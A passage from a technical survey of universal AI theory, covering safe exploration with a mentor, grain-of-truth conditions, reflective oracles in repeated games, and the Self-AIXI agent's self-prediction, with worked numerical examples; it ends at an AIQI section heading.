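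A calculation in the paper illustrates how a Bayesian agent can make this choice. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a test action gives 0 until some unknown step, after which it always gives 1. That step may never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failed test lowers the value by 0.05. At the first step, the agent believes that the test works with probability ¼, so testing is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, and the agent should test. If a test fails at step 100, the probability that the action will ever work falls to 1/103. Another test is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop. Given their theorem, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable that AIXI tends to stop exploring.

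The assumption that there is no heaven is mild. It holds in the grid worlds, where the dispenser limits the value to 0.75, but not behind the good door, where every reward is 1. If designers gave an agent almost maximal rewards forever and the agent could recognise this, it could stop exploring, but its policy would then stay fixed. The paper adds that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even where a heaven is accessible.

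The definition of incapacitation requires only that no recognisable opportunity keeps offering at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent. Suppose that an agent keeps improving its protection, so that its second attempt to destroy itself would succeed with probability 1/4, its third with probability 1/9, and its nth with probability 1/n². No attempt is ever impossible, but the agent survives all of them from the second onwards with probability ½. It would count as incapacitated, although it has only become robust. A summary in the same discussion, written for the Alignment Newsletter, uses a narrower meaning, that destroying the agent has become physically impossible. Since this seems unlikely, the summary's prediction is that the agent will be destroyed. The authors chose the word because an advanced agent in the real world can normally destroy itself, and losing that ability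 would mean losing many others. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program.

The paper states a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, about opportunities that recur for a positive share of all steps. This version needs a limit on how long the accident takes, which the paper does not impose. The proof shows that the agent cannot spend a positive share of its time one action away from heaven, but this does not imply the paper's conclusion that the agent is in that position only finitely often.

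For example, suppose that up gives a reward of 0.5, down gives 0, ten downs in a row destroy the agent, and the discount factor is 0.9. Even if the tenth down led to heaven instead, starting the sequence would be worth only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, which is less than always playing up. A weakly optimal agent can therefore avoid destruction by stopping every run after nine downs, as long as such runs are rare. For accidents that take at most seven downs, a heaven in the same place would be worth at least 0.53 from the start, which is more than always playing up, so the conclusion holds.

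The paper lists Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. Catt's thesis changes this to optimal in mean, which is what the proof shows. The argument for short accidents also applies to optimality in mean, because an expected gap that tends to zero rules out a large gap that recurs for a positive share of the time.

Neither theorem establishes how soon the agent will be destroyed. According to the newsletter summary, some exploration is also safe. For example, a person can be confident that an unfamiliar food is not poisonous without knowing whether it will taste good. An agent with a good model could likewise explore only where it expects no permanent harm. But it would then leave some things untried, which the proof shows a strongly optimal agent cannot do.

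### Exploring through a mentor

The paper's alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by sometimes letting a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. Otherwise, it takes the optimal action under its mixture.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over possible mentor policies, both with finite entropy and a positive weight on the truth. Let I(m, t) be the information it expects to gain, about the environment and the mentor's policy together, if the mentor chooses the next m actions from step t. Mentee defers at step t with probability

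β(t) = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · I(m, t − k)}

where the sum runs over all lengths m and all k below m. Inq calculates how much it would learn from the most informative plan, whereas Mentee calculates how much it would learn by watching the mentor.

If the horizon is bounded, β(t) tends to zero with probability one, and in the limit Mentee's value is at least that of the mentor's policy. The proof is similar to the one for Inq. Only a finite amount of information is available, so Mentee defers less and less, and its forecasts for the mentor's policy become correct. Merging makes its forecasts for its own policy correct as well. If its own policy remained worse than the mentor's, these forecasts would eventually show the difference, and Mentee would change its behaviour.

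The mentor does not have to be nearly optimal, and Mentee may outperform it. An agent that always deferred would trivially match the mentor, but it could never do better and would take up all the mentor's time.

This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it does not make the agent safe. Suppose a mentor always waits at the door, and Mentee gives a weight of 0.6 to the door being good. Opening the door has a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the mixture, so Mentee opens it without exploring, even if the door is bad. The theorem still holds afterwards, because the mentor would also get nothing behind the bad door. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is safe.

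They also note that if a mentor can recognise dangerous actions, it would be better to let the mentor block them. Mentee is meant for cases where the mentor avoids a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but would not recognise the danger if the agent started it.

The experiments tested Mentee in 10 × 10 grids where each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. In 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had access to the mentor, but it shows that an agent can outperform a safe but aimless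 mentor with fairly little help.

Later work avoids two difficult requirements of the Bayesian approach: that the prior contains the truth and that the agent can feasibly update its beliefs. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a new input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs. Small risks therefore accumulate. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a probability of only about 0.37 of avoiding it in all of them.

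They prove that, in general, an agent that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The result is better under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and the second is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. An agent can then bring both its rate of questions and its total regret to zero as the number of rounds grows. This regret counts from the first round, so an agent that ruins itself early does not meet the standard.

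In that model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible transitions, where the agent also has to collect reward. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its regret per step and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero.

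## Grain of truth and the problem of predicting oneself

The optimality proofs for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all assume that the true environment has positive weight in the agent's prior. This is easy to ensure for a single agent in a computable environment, but difficult when the environment contains a second agent that is trying to predict the first.

### Kalai and Lehrer's condition

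Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the other players' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best strategy given those beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, the players learn to predict future play accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium. In the abstract of their working paper, they describe beliefs as containing a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability to the opponent's true strategy.

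Their theorem needs only absolute continuity, the weaker condition behind merging, which requires the player to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true strategies. Suppose an opponent starts with heads, switches to tails with probability ½ in each round, and then plays tails forever. The player considers only opponents who switch at a fixed round, and gives the one who switches at round N a weight of 3/4ᴺ. The true strategy has no weight, because it randomises and none of the candidates do. But the opponent almost surely switches in some round, and the player considers every round possible, so absolute continuity holds and the player's forecasts merge with the truth.

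Absolute continuity alone does not give the fixed bound on forecasting errors that positive weight gives. In the example, a switch at round N is 2ᴺ/3 times as likely as the player believes. This ratio is about 341 at round 10 and grows without limit as N increases. Thompson sampling also needs positive weight because it can never draw a hypothesis with zero weight.

Even absolute continuity fails if the opponent tosses a fair coin in every round and the player considers only deterministic computable strategies. The player then believes that play will follow one of countably many sequences, but the coin produces each of them with probability zero.

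*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) turns these conditions into properties of a class of policies and a class of games. For any one player, the game and the other players' policies together form an ordinary environment. The weak property requires the player's beliefs to satisfy absolute continuity for every such environment that the two classes allow, and the strong property requires them to give each of these environments positive weight. Both also require the class of policies to contain a Bayes-optimal policy for the player's beliefs. Otherwise a player's beliefs could cover every opponent except one who reasons as the player does. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that meets all these requirements.

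For a single agent, only the requirement about beliefs matters. AIXI meets it in every computable environment, including those with computable opponents, because it gives each environment positive weight. For example, one program can simulate both the rules of a game and an opponent who always repeats the agent's last move. AIXI is not computable, so it is outside the class of policies it can predict this way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two such agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

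### Two players who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. The loser gets 0. Suppose the players repeat this game forever, know the rules, see each other's moves, and give positive weight to every computable policy of the opponent.

Suppose also that player 2's Bayes-optimal policy is deterministic and computable. Player 1 could then run player 2's program before each round and play the same side. This copying policy is computable, so player 2 gives it positive weight. Against it, player 2 loses every round, so its value is 0, and merging makes its estimate of that value tend to 0 as well. But tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so the estimated value of a Bayes-optimal policy cannot fall below 0.5. Player 2's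 policy therefore cannot be computable.

Computable randomisation does not help, at least if player 2 is impatient. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, and player 1 computes player 2's action probabilities and plays the likelier side, or heads if they are tied. Player 2 learns to predict this move with near certainty. Playing the opposite side is then worth at least about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while playing the same side is worth at most about 0.5. A Bayes-optimal player 2 would therefore always play the opposite side, which contradicts the assumption that player 1 plays a side player 2 is at least as likely to choose.

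The same reasoning applies to player 1, so neither player's policy is in the class that the other considers. If both policies are deterministic, at least one player's beliefs must also violate absolute continuity. If absolute continuity held for both players, each would eventually predict the other's next move almost with certainty and, with a discount factor of 0.5, choose the winning side, but they cannot both win the same round.

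The same problem recurs in a larger class. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but not, in general, an opponent who uses the same oracle.

Some small classes do have a grain of truth. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating in any single round, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains the policies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If a Bayes-optimal player expects an opponent from this class, it cooperates until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defects forever, so its policy is also in the class. Leike and colleagues point out that if tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class no longer has a grain of truth.

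### How a reflective oracle works

Even if two players know each other's programs, they can't both predict each other by running them. Each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever make a move. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) replace the simulation with a call to an oracle that both players can use.

A query consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and may call the same oracle, even about itself. Every call gets an independent answer. For programs that are certain to return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions:

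- If M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or randomise between them.

Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No fixed answer is correct. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If this were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and the program would never return 1. If it were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the program would always return 1. The only consistent solution is q = ½, because the probability of returning 1 then equals the threshold, and the oracle may randomise in that case. With a threshold of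 0.3, the solution is q = 0.7.

Plotting the probabilities of yes that the conditions allow for each q shows why randomising makes a solution possible. The graph is at 1 for q below ½ and at 0 for q above ½. At q = ½, every value from 0 to 1 is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two parts. The connected graph must cross the diagonal, and where it crosses, the oracle's actual probability is an allowed one. Without the vertical line, the graph could jump over the diagonal, leaving no solution.

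Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to all programs at once. They give every query a probability of a yes answer and every program a probability of returning 1. These numbers constrain each other. If a program's next step is a coin toss or an oracle call, its probability of returning 1 is the average over the possible results. A query's probability of yes must be 1 or 0 unless the program's probability of returning 1 equals the threshold. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment satisfies all these constraints. The theorem applies because the allowed values always form a non-empty, closed and convex set, which has no sudden gaps as the other numbers change.

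Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat it as returning 1 with any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, which turns an incomplete forecast into a proper probability distribution. In the strict version of the definition, the oracle uses one number in this range to answer all queries. A program can then find that number to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

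### A class that contains its own optimal policies

For a fixed reflective oracle, the class M contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, where the oracle assigns any probability the program leaves unassigned. Leike and colleagues show that programs with access to the same oracle can carry out the Bayes-optimal policies for M.

The construction starts with the mixture. A program can list all the programs that may call the oracle and combine their forecasts, using prior weights that it can approximate from below. The resulting mixture may be incomplete, but the oracle completes it, so the completed mixture is an environment in M. It still gives every history at least that history's probability in the true environment times the true environment's prior weight, so merging works as before.

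The remaining step is to choose an action. A program with the oracle can approximate the value of each action in the mixture to any precision, and the oracle also resolves the ties that make exact AIXI hard to compute. To decide between actions α and β, the agent constructs a program that returns 1 with probability

(Q(α) − Q(β) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than ½. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the agent chooses α. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but both actions are then optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one with the best so far.

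The Bayes-optimal policy is thus a program with access to the oracle. An environment that contains a Bayesian agent over M is also such a program, so it belongs to M, and every other Bayesian agent over M assigns it positive weight.

Matching pennies shows how this circularity can be resolved. Let two players who know each other's programs play one round, and let s be the probability that player 2 chooses heads. Player 1's expected payoff is s for heads and 1 − s for tails, so the program it asks the oracle about returns 1 with probability (s − (1 − s) + 1)/2 = s. Player 1 therefore chooses heads if s is above ½ and tails if it is below. Player 2 does the opposite with player 1's probability. The only consistent solution is for both to choose heads with probability ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Player 1 can no longer win reliably by asking the oracle for player 2's move and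 copying it, because the oracle's answer is randomized separately and matches the actual move only half the time.

### Approximating the oracle

Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm builds partial oracles in stages. At stage k, it assigns to each of the first k queries a probability of answering yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that no assigned probability contradicts the results so far. If the assignment passes, the algorithm extends it to one more query with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

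Each stage has only finitely many choices, and since a reflective oracle exists, at least one path can be extended forever. The algorithm therefore changes its choice at each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. However, it cannot determine when a stage has become final.

Because such an oracle is limit computable, reflective oracles cannot in general decide whether programs halt. If they could, a program could use this ability to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, and then do the opposite. Unlike the program in the earlier example, this one would calculate the answer instead of asking the oracle for it, so randomised answers would not avoid the contradiction.

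With a limit-computable oracle, the Bayes-optimal policies for its class are also limit computable, including how they break ties. This is a better upper bound than the one known for exact AIXI. The improvement depends on the choice of the class M, which contains every computable environment but not every environment that a program can only approximate from below.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the limit-computable construction to programs with more than two possible outputs and let players have different sets of actions. They use a single oracle for all players. Separate oracles would not work, because each would have to answer questions about the others. The single oracle takes the type of output into account, so that probability missing from player 1's policy goes only to player 1's actions.

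### Players who know the game

The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately for Bayesian agents over M and that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, but this knowledge is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the paper, state that it did not formulate or prove a solution to the original problem entirely correctly.

Their own proof constructs a single policy ζ that represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every policy that a program with the oracle can carry out, ζ gives each sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives it. Constructing ζ is difficult because priors based on program length have weights that sum to less than 1, and programs can only approximate these weights from below. The program for ζ therefore queries the oracle about its own completed forecasts and uses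 the answers to scale the next one.

If every player in a computable repeated game knows their own payoffs, observes all moves, and responds optimally to the belief that each opponent follows ζ, then with probability one, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with strong discounting, both players end up choosing each side with a probability of about ½, although neither is instructed to randomise. A player who considers both sides equally good leaves the choice to the oracle, whose random answers make the player unpredictable.

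### Players who do not know the game

In the more general setting, the players play one infinitely long game, which need not repeat. The game uses the full history and all players' latest actions to produce a percept for each player, and each player sees only its own percept. The game can involve hidden information, cooperation or conflict. The players don't know the rules or how many opponents they have, if any.

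Bayesian players can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Dogmatic priors keep both players on these patterns, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Both may correctly predict what happens, but their policies never approach an equilibrium. If player 2 knew the rules, it would know that it could win half the rounds by tossing a coin, so it would not keep a policy that wins only a third.

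Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this because it is optimal in mean in M and each player's environment belongs to M. Wyeth and colleagues show that the Thompson sampler is itself a program that uses the oracle if its prior weights sum to 1 and it can compute them to any precision. With a limit-computable oracle, the sampler is limit computable too. If all players use it in a computable game, the probability that any given player is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

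The proof treats each player as a single agent in its own environment, so it also applies to any other policies that are optimal in mean and that programs with access to the oracle can carry out.

The result covers only situations that the players reach, because Thompson samplers typically do not learn how others would respond in situations that never occur. Fully informed players, by contrast, can use the oracle to play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which their policies are optimal after every possible history. An equilibrium may also be bad for everyone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting forever is a best response to an opponent who does the same.

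### The impossibility results and the shared oracle

Earlier theorems seemed to rule out large classes with a grain of truth. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of policies can satisfy several natural conditions at once. One condition is that for every random policy, the class contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random policy gives at least some fixed probability. The class of policies with a reflective oracle violates this condition. It contains a random policy that, at each step t, uses the oracle to predict what the tth program would do and takes the other action. Every deterministic policy in the class is one of these programs, so at some step it takes an action that the random policy never takes.

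Foster and Young found games in which perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), they describe a feedback loop in which one player's attempt to predict the other changes the other's behaviour, making the prediction wrong. As Wyeth and colleagues explain, Foster and Young add a small random number from a continuous distribution to each payoff. Rational players randomise only if two actions have exactly equal value, and the added numbers make the probability of such a tie zero.

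They reply that all payoffs in their class are computable, and that the oracle can complete unfinished forecasts so that the values are exactly equal. This removes the contradiction but restricts the positive result to computable payoffs. Because only countably many payoffs are computable, a continuous distribution gives them total probability zero. The two theorems therefore concern different games, and the positive one depends on exact ties.

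No reflective oracle is computable. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical, but argue that a limit-computable oracle can at least be a starting point for practical methods. A real program would eventually have to stop refining the oracle's answers, and the theorems do not cover players that do that. Wyeth and colleagues note that people also have to stop reasoning about each other's reasoning eventually, and suggest reflective oracles as one possible model of how they do so.

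The existence of many reflective oracles is a more serious problem. Suppose that two drivers get a reward of 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. One oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes both choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a one-round game has an oracle that produces it. Sharing an oracle therefore gives the players some of the coordination they would otherwise have to achieve themselves. If they used different oracles, one player's policy might lie outside the class the other considers, and the other would then lack a grain of truth.

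Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for human players. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The class contains all computable environments whichever reflective oracle is chosen, but they leave open whether anything else belongs to it for every oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a different construction, a mixture over programs that can call an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. Its existence theorem also implies that agents inside such a program have a grain of truth about one another.

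The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use the same oracle for its own behaviour and for its environment. The environment does not have to use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class. This matters for Self-AIXI, which needs a grain of truth about its own policy. The corresponding condition for AIQI concerns its own returns.

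## Self-AIXI: replacing planning with self-prediction

At every step, AIXI searches all possible futures for the best plan and takes its first action, so it does not need to predict its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) proposed a universal agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces this search with predictions of its own actions. The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which train a neural network to predict the moves that their search will choose. The network stores the results of past searches, whereas a pure planner starts from nothing at every step. Catt and colleagues asked whether an agent could rely entirely on such predictions and still become as good as AIXI.

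### Two mixtures and one maximum

Self-AIXI uses the same mixture environment ξ as AIXI. It also has a countable class P of policies and a prior that gives each of them a positive weight ω(π). Its forecast of its own next action is the mixture policy

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h), with the sum over all π in P.

The agent treats its own actions as data. After each action, it increases the weight of every policy that gave the action a higher probability than ζ did.

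For each available action a, Self-AIXI computes the action-value Q(ζ, ξ, h, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes a now, ζ chooses all later actions and ξ generates the percepts. It then takes the action with the highest value. AIXI instead assumes that it will take the best action at every later step too.

An example from *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows the difference. An agent on an island can stay or jump into the water, and once in the water it can swim to a better island or sink. Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step and jumping gives 0. Swimming gives 1 at that step and every step after, while sinking gives 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent knows these rules.

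AIXI works backwards. In the water, the better option is worth 1, so jumping is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting would only lower this value, as with the good door, so AIXI jumps.

Self-AIXI values being in the water according to what it predicts it would do there. If ζ predicts that the agent would swim with probability 0.6, being in the water is worth 0.6 and jumping is worth 0.54, which is more than staying, so the agent jumps. Once in the water, it compares 1 for swimming with 0 for not swimming, and swims. This is better than it predicted, and the policies that swim gain weight. A single maximisation per step can thus gradually improve the agent's predictions of its own behaviour, which leads to better choices earlier on.

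If ζ predicts swimming with probability 0.5, however, jumping is worth only 0.45, and the agent stays.

Self-AIXI is still model-based. To calculate these values, it must predict what follows each action, and in an unknown environment it uses ξ to predict percepts. Kim and Lee describe the agent as simulating a model of itself inside a model of the environment. An exact calculation must still cover every possible future, as AIXI's does, but Self-AIXI only needs an average over these futures, which is easy to estimate by sampling. A thousand simulated futures give an estimate of an action's value with a standard error of at most 0.016. AIXI needs the best choice at every branch, which random samples do not directly provide.

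Catt and colleagues compared approximate versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. Self-AIXI earned more reward per step in a maze (1.08 against −1.0), a hidden-tiger problem (0.5 against −0.29) and a 4 × 4 grid (0.24 against 0). The two performed about equally in a simple form of poker and in rock-paper-scissors. The evidence is limited because each agent had only one run of 10,000 steps per environment. Both agents also used tree search and took some random actions. The self-model only replaced random moves in the simulated futures, so the experiment did not test an agent without planning.

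### What the theorem proves

The main theorem compares Self-AIXI with AIXI in the mixture ξ. For every environment μ in the class M, the expected value of

V∗(ξ, h) − V(Self-AIXI, ξ, h)

tends to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces in μ. Self-AIXI thus becomes nearly Bayes-optimal, but it may remain far from optimal in μ. With equal weights on the good door and the bad door, for example, an agent that waits forever satisfies the theorem perfectly. Catt and colleagues chose this standard deliberately. They consider asymptotic optimality too strong, partly because of the theorem that agents with such guarantees end up destroyed or incapacitated.

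The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The true environment belongs to M.
- Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to P.
- Self-AIXI satisfies a condition that Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy, and that Kim and Lee call off-policy sensibility.

The proof begins with the second assumption. Because the agent's true policy has positive weight in ζ, the merging theorem applies to the agent's actions as well as to percepts, and ζ learns to predict what the agent will do. On average, the action that Self-AIXI chooses then has an estimated value barely higher than that of the behavior ζ predicted. Let β bound this remaining one-step improvement.

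A policy can be far from optimal even when changing a single action would improve it only slightly, because the best plan might begin with an action that pays off only if the agent behaves well afterwards. Under the third assumption, explained below, the expected shortfall of ζ from the optimal value in ξ is at most β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), where α is a constant from the assumption. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 0.018. Since β tends to zero, so does the shortfall.

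These expectations are over histories drawn from ξ. Under the first assumption, the result also holds for μ, where the expected shortfall is at most 1/w(μ) times as large.

Two further theorems concern the value in μ, under additional assumptions. Self-AIXI's value in μ approaches that of AIXI's policy if ξ learns, from data generated by Self-AIXI, to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy. Self-AIXI is also self-optimizing under conditions like those for AIXI, if the forecast ζ eventually does about as well in ξ as some self-optimizing policy. Catt and colleagues had not found any interesting classes that meet all these conditions.

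### Putting the agent in its own policy class

Catt and colleagues did not name a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's policy. The class of all computable policies is not an obvious candidate, because Self-AIXI, like AIXI, is incomputable for such large classes. They suggest adding the missing policy to the class with some weight, but this changes ζ. The agent may then choose differently, so the added policy may no longer be the agent's policy.

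Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles. If P and M contain all the policies and environments, respectively, that programs with access to the same oracle can generate, then Self-AIXI's policy belongs to P for the same reason the Bayes-optimal policy does.

They also correct the definition of the agent. One equation in the 2023 paper weights the policies by their probabilities before the agent updates on the action being considered, but the rest of the paper implies that the update should come first. The choice can change what the agent does. Suppose that P contains only two policies for the island, each with weight ½. The cautious policy always stays but would swim if it were ever in the water. The random policy tosses a coin at every decision.

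With the uncorrected equation, the agent expects to swim with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 after jumping. Jumping is worth 0.675, so the agent jumps. With the corrected definition, jumping implies that the agent is following the random policy, because the cautious policy never jumps. The agent then expects to swim with probability only ½, so jumping is worth 0.45 and the agent stays.

Wyeth and colleagues describe the corrected agent as following evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. The uncorrected equation is closer to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects.

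### What the off-policy condition assumes

The corrected agent in this example satisfies the first two assumptions. It knows the environment, and it gives weight ½ to its own policy. That policy is the cautious one, since the agent always stays but would swim if it were in the water. As it keeps staying, the random policy loses weight, and the agent soon predicts its own future almost perfectly. Yet it never jumps, because a jump would still rule out the cautious policy. Its value remains at 0.5, while AIXI's is 0.9.

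Only the off-policy condition excludes this case. Let Δ(h) be the amount by which the value of the forecast policy ζ falls short of the optimal value in ξ after history h. The condition requires the average shortfall after any action to be at most 1 + α times the average shortfall after the agent's own next action, where 1 + α < 1/γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the shortfall after another action can be up to about 11 per cent larger.

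On the island, the agent chooses to stay, and the shortfall afterwards is close to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. After a jump, the expected value under ζ is 0.5 and the optimum is 1, so the shortfall is 0.5. The condition fails because this shortfall is 25 per cent larger.

(Catt and colleagues state the condition for Self-AIXI's own policy, but their proof needs it for ζ. The own policy would swim, so its shortfall in the water is 0. It meets the condition in this example, although the conclusion of the theorem is false there.)

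The condition becomes more demanding as the agent improves. If the shortfall after its usual actions is only 0.01, the shortfall after any other action can be at most about 0.011 on average. The agent must have nearly correct value estimates even for actions it stopped taking long ago or never took. Merging does not ensure this, because it only corrects forecasts about what the agent actually does.

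Wyeth writes that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, it amounts to knowing in advance that the agent would swim, even though it has never jumped. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic classes of environments. But the island is a simple environment, and the failure comes from the agent's beliefs about itself. Nor would a larger policy class be enough to prevent it. If the prior gives a weight of 0.95 to policies that always stay, and makes sinking as likely as swimming after any jump, the agent still stays. Wyeth and colleagues leave the condition aside in their own treatment of Self-AIXI, and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of classes. (Kim and Lee later avoided it by adding random exploration to Self-AIXI.)

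Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one, that the agent assigns a high enough probability to continuing to act as it does in the true environment. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may still underestimate actions it does not take. In the two-policy example, even if the cautious policy starts with a weight of 0.99, a jump rules it out and leaves all the weight on the random policy, so the agent still values jumping at 0.45.

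This self-doubt is sometimes justified. Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to such a room because each time it plans to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from experience that it misbehaves there and stay out. Planning ahead makes an agent confident that it will swim, but also prevents it from learning that something may interfere with its later actions.

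### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its percepts change only the weights of environments. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent instead has a single mixture over what the paper calls universes. Each universe predicts the agent's actions and percepts together, so the agent's action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

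This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against another agent that may be its copy. Both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that assigns the same probability q to the other cooperating, whatever it does itself, expects 0.6q from cooperation and 0.3 + 0.7q from defection, so it always defects. But suppose the agent's mixture assigns probability 0.9 to the other agent choosing the same action as it does, whichever action that is. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and defection has 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, so the agent cooperates. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice has no influence on the other player.

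The paper argues that a prior based on program length naturally leads to such beliefs. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe needs about 2,000 bits to specify two unrelated agents of this size, but little more than 1,000 to specify two copies of the same agent. The paper proves that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

With a shared reflective oracle, the choice between one mixture and two mainly affects what the agent believes at first. Wyeth observes that in this case the joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Self-AIXI could therefore learn that its actions and its environment are related, and an agent with a joint mixture could learn that they are not.

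Joint prediction also requires a grain of truth, now about the whole universe, including the agent. The paper meets this requirement with the Reflective Universal Inductor, its alternative to reflective oracles.

Given a grain of truth, the paper proves that several such agents come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is close to a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to the other agents' actions. Reaching an equilibrium based on the true relations between the agents requires additional conditions. The main guarantee is therefore weaker than asymptotic optimality, because merging does not rule out false beliefs about actions an agent never takes.

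## AIQI: predicting returns instead of percepts

Self-AIXI replaces AIXI's search for a plan with predictions of its own actions, but it still has to predict percepts. AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) predicts its own future return for each available action, instead of predicting percepts or its own actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. Practical algorithms such as Q-learning also learn action-values without a model, but Kim and Lee cite three works from 2018 to 2024 that list an optimality proof for a model-free agent in general environments as an open problem.

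### Why ordinary Q-learning does not carry over

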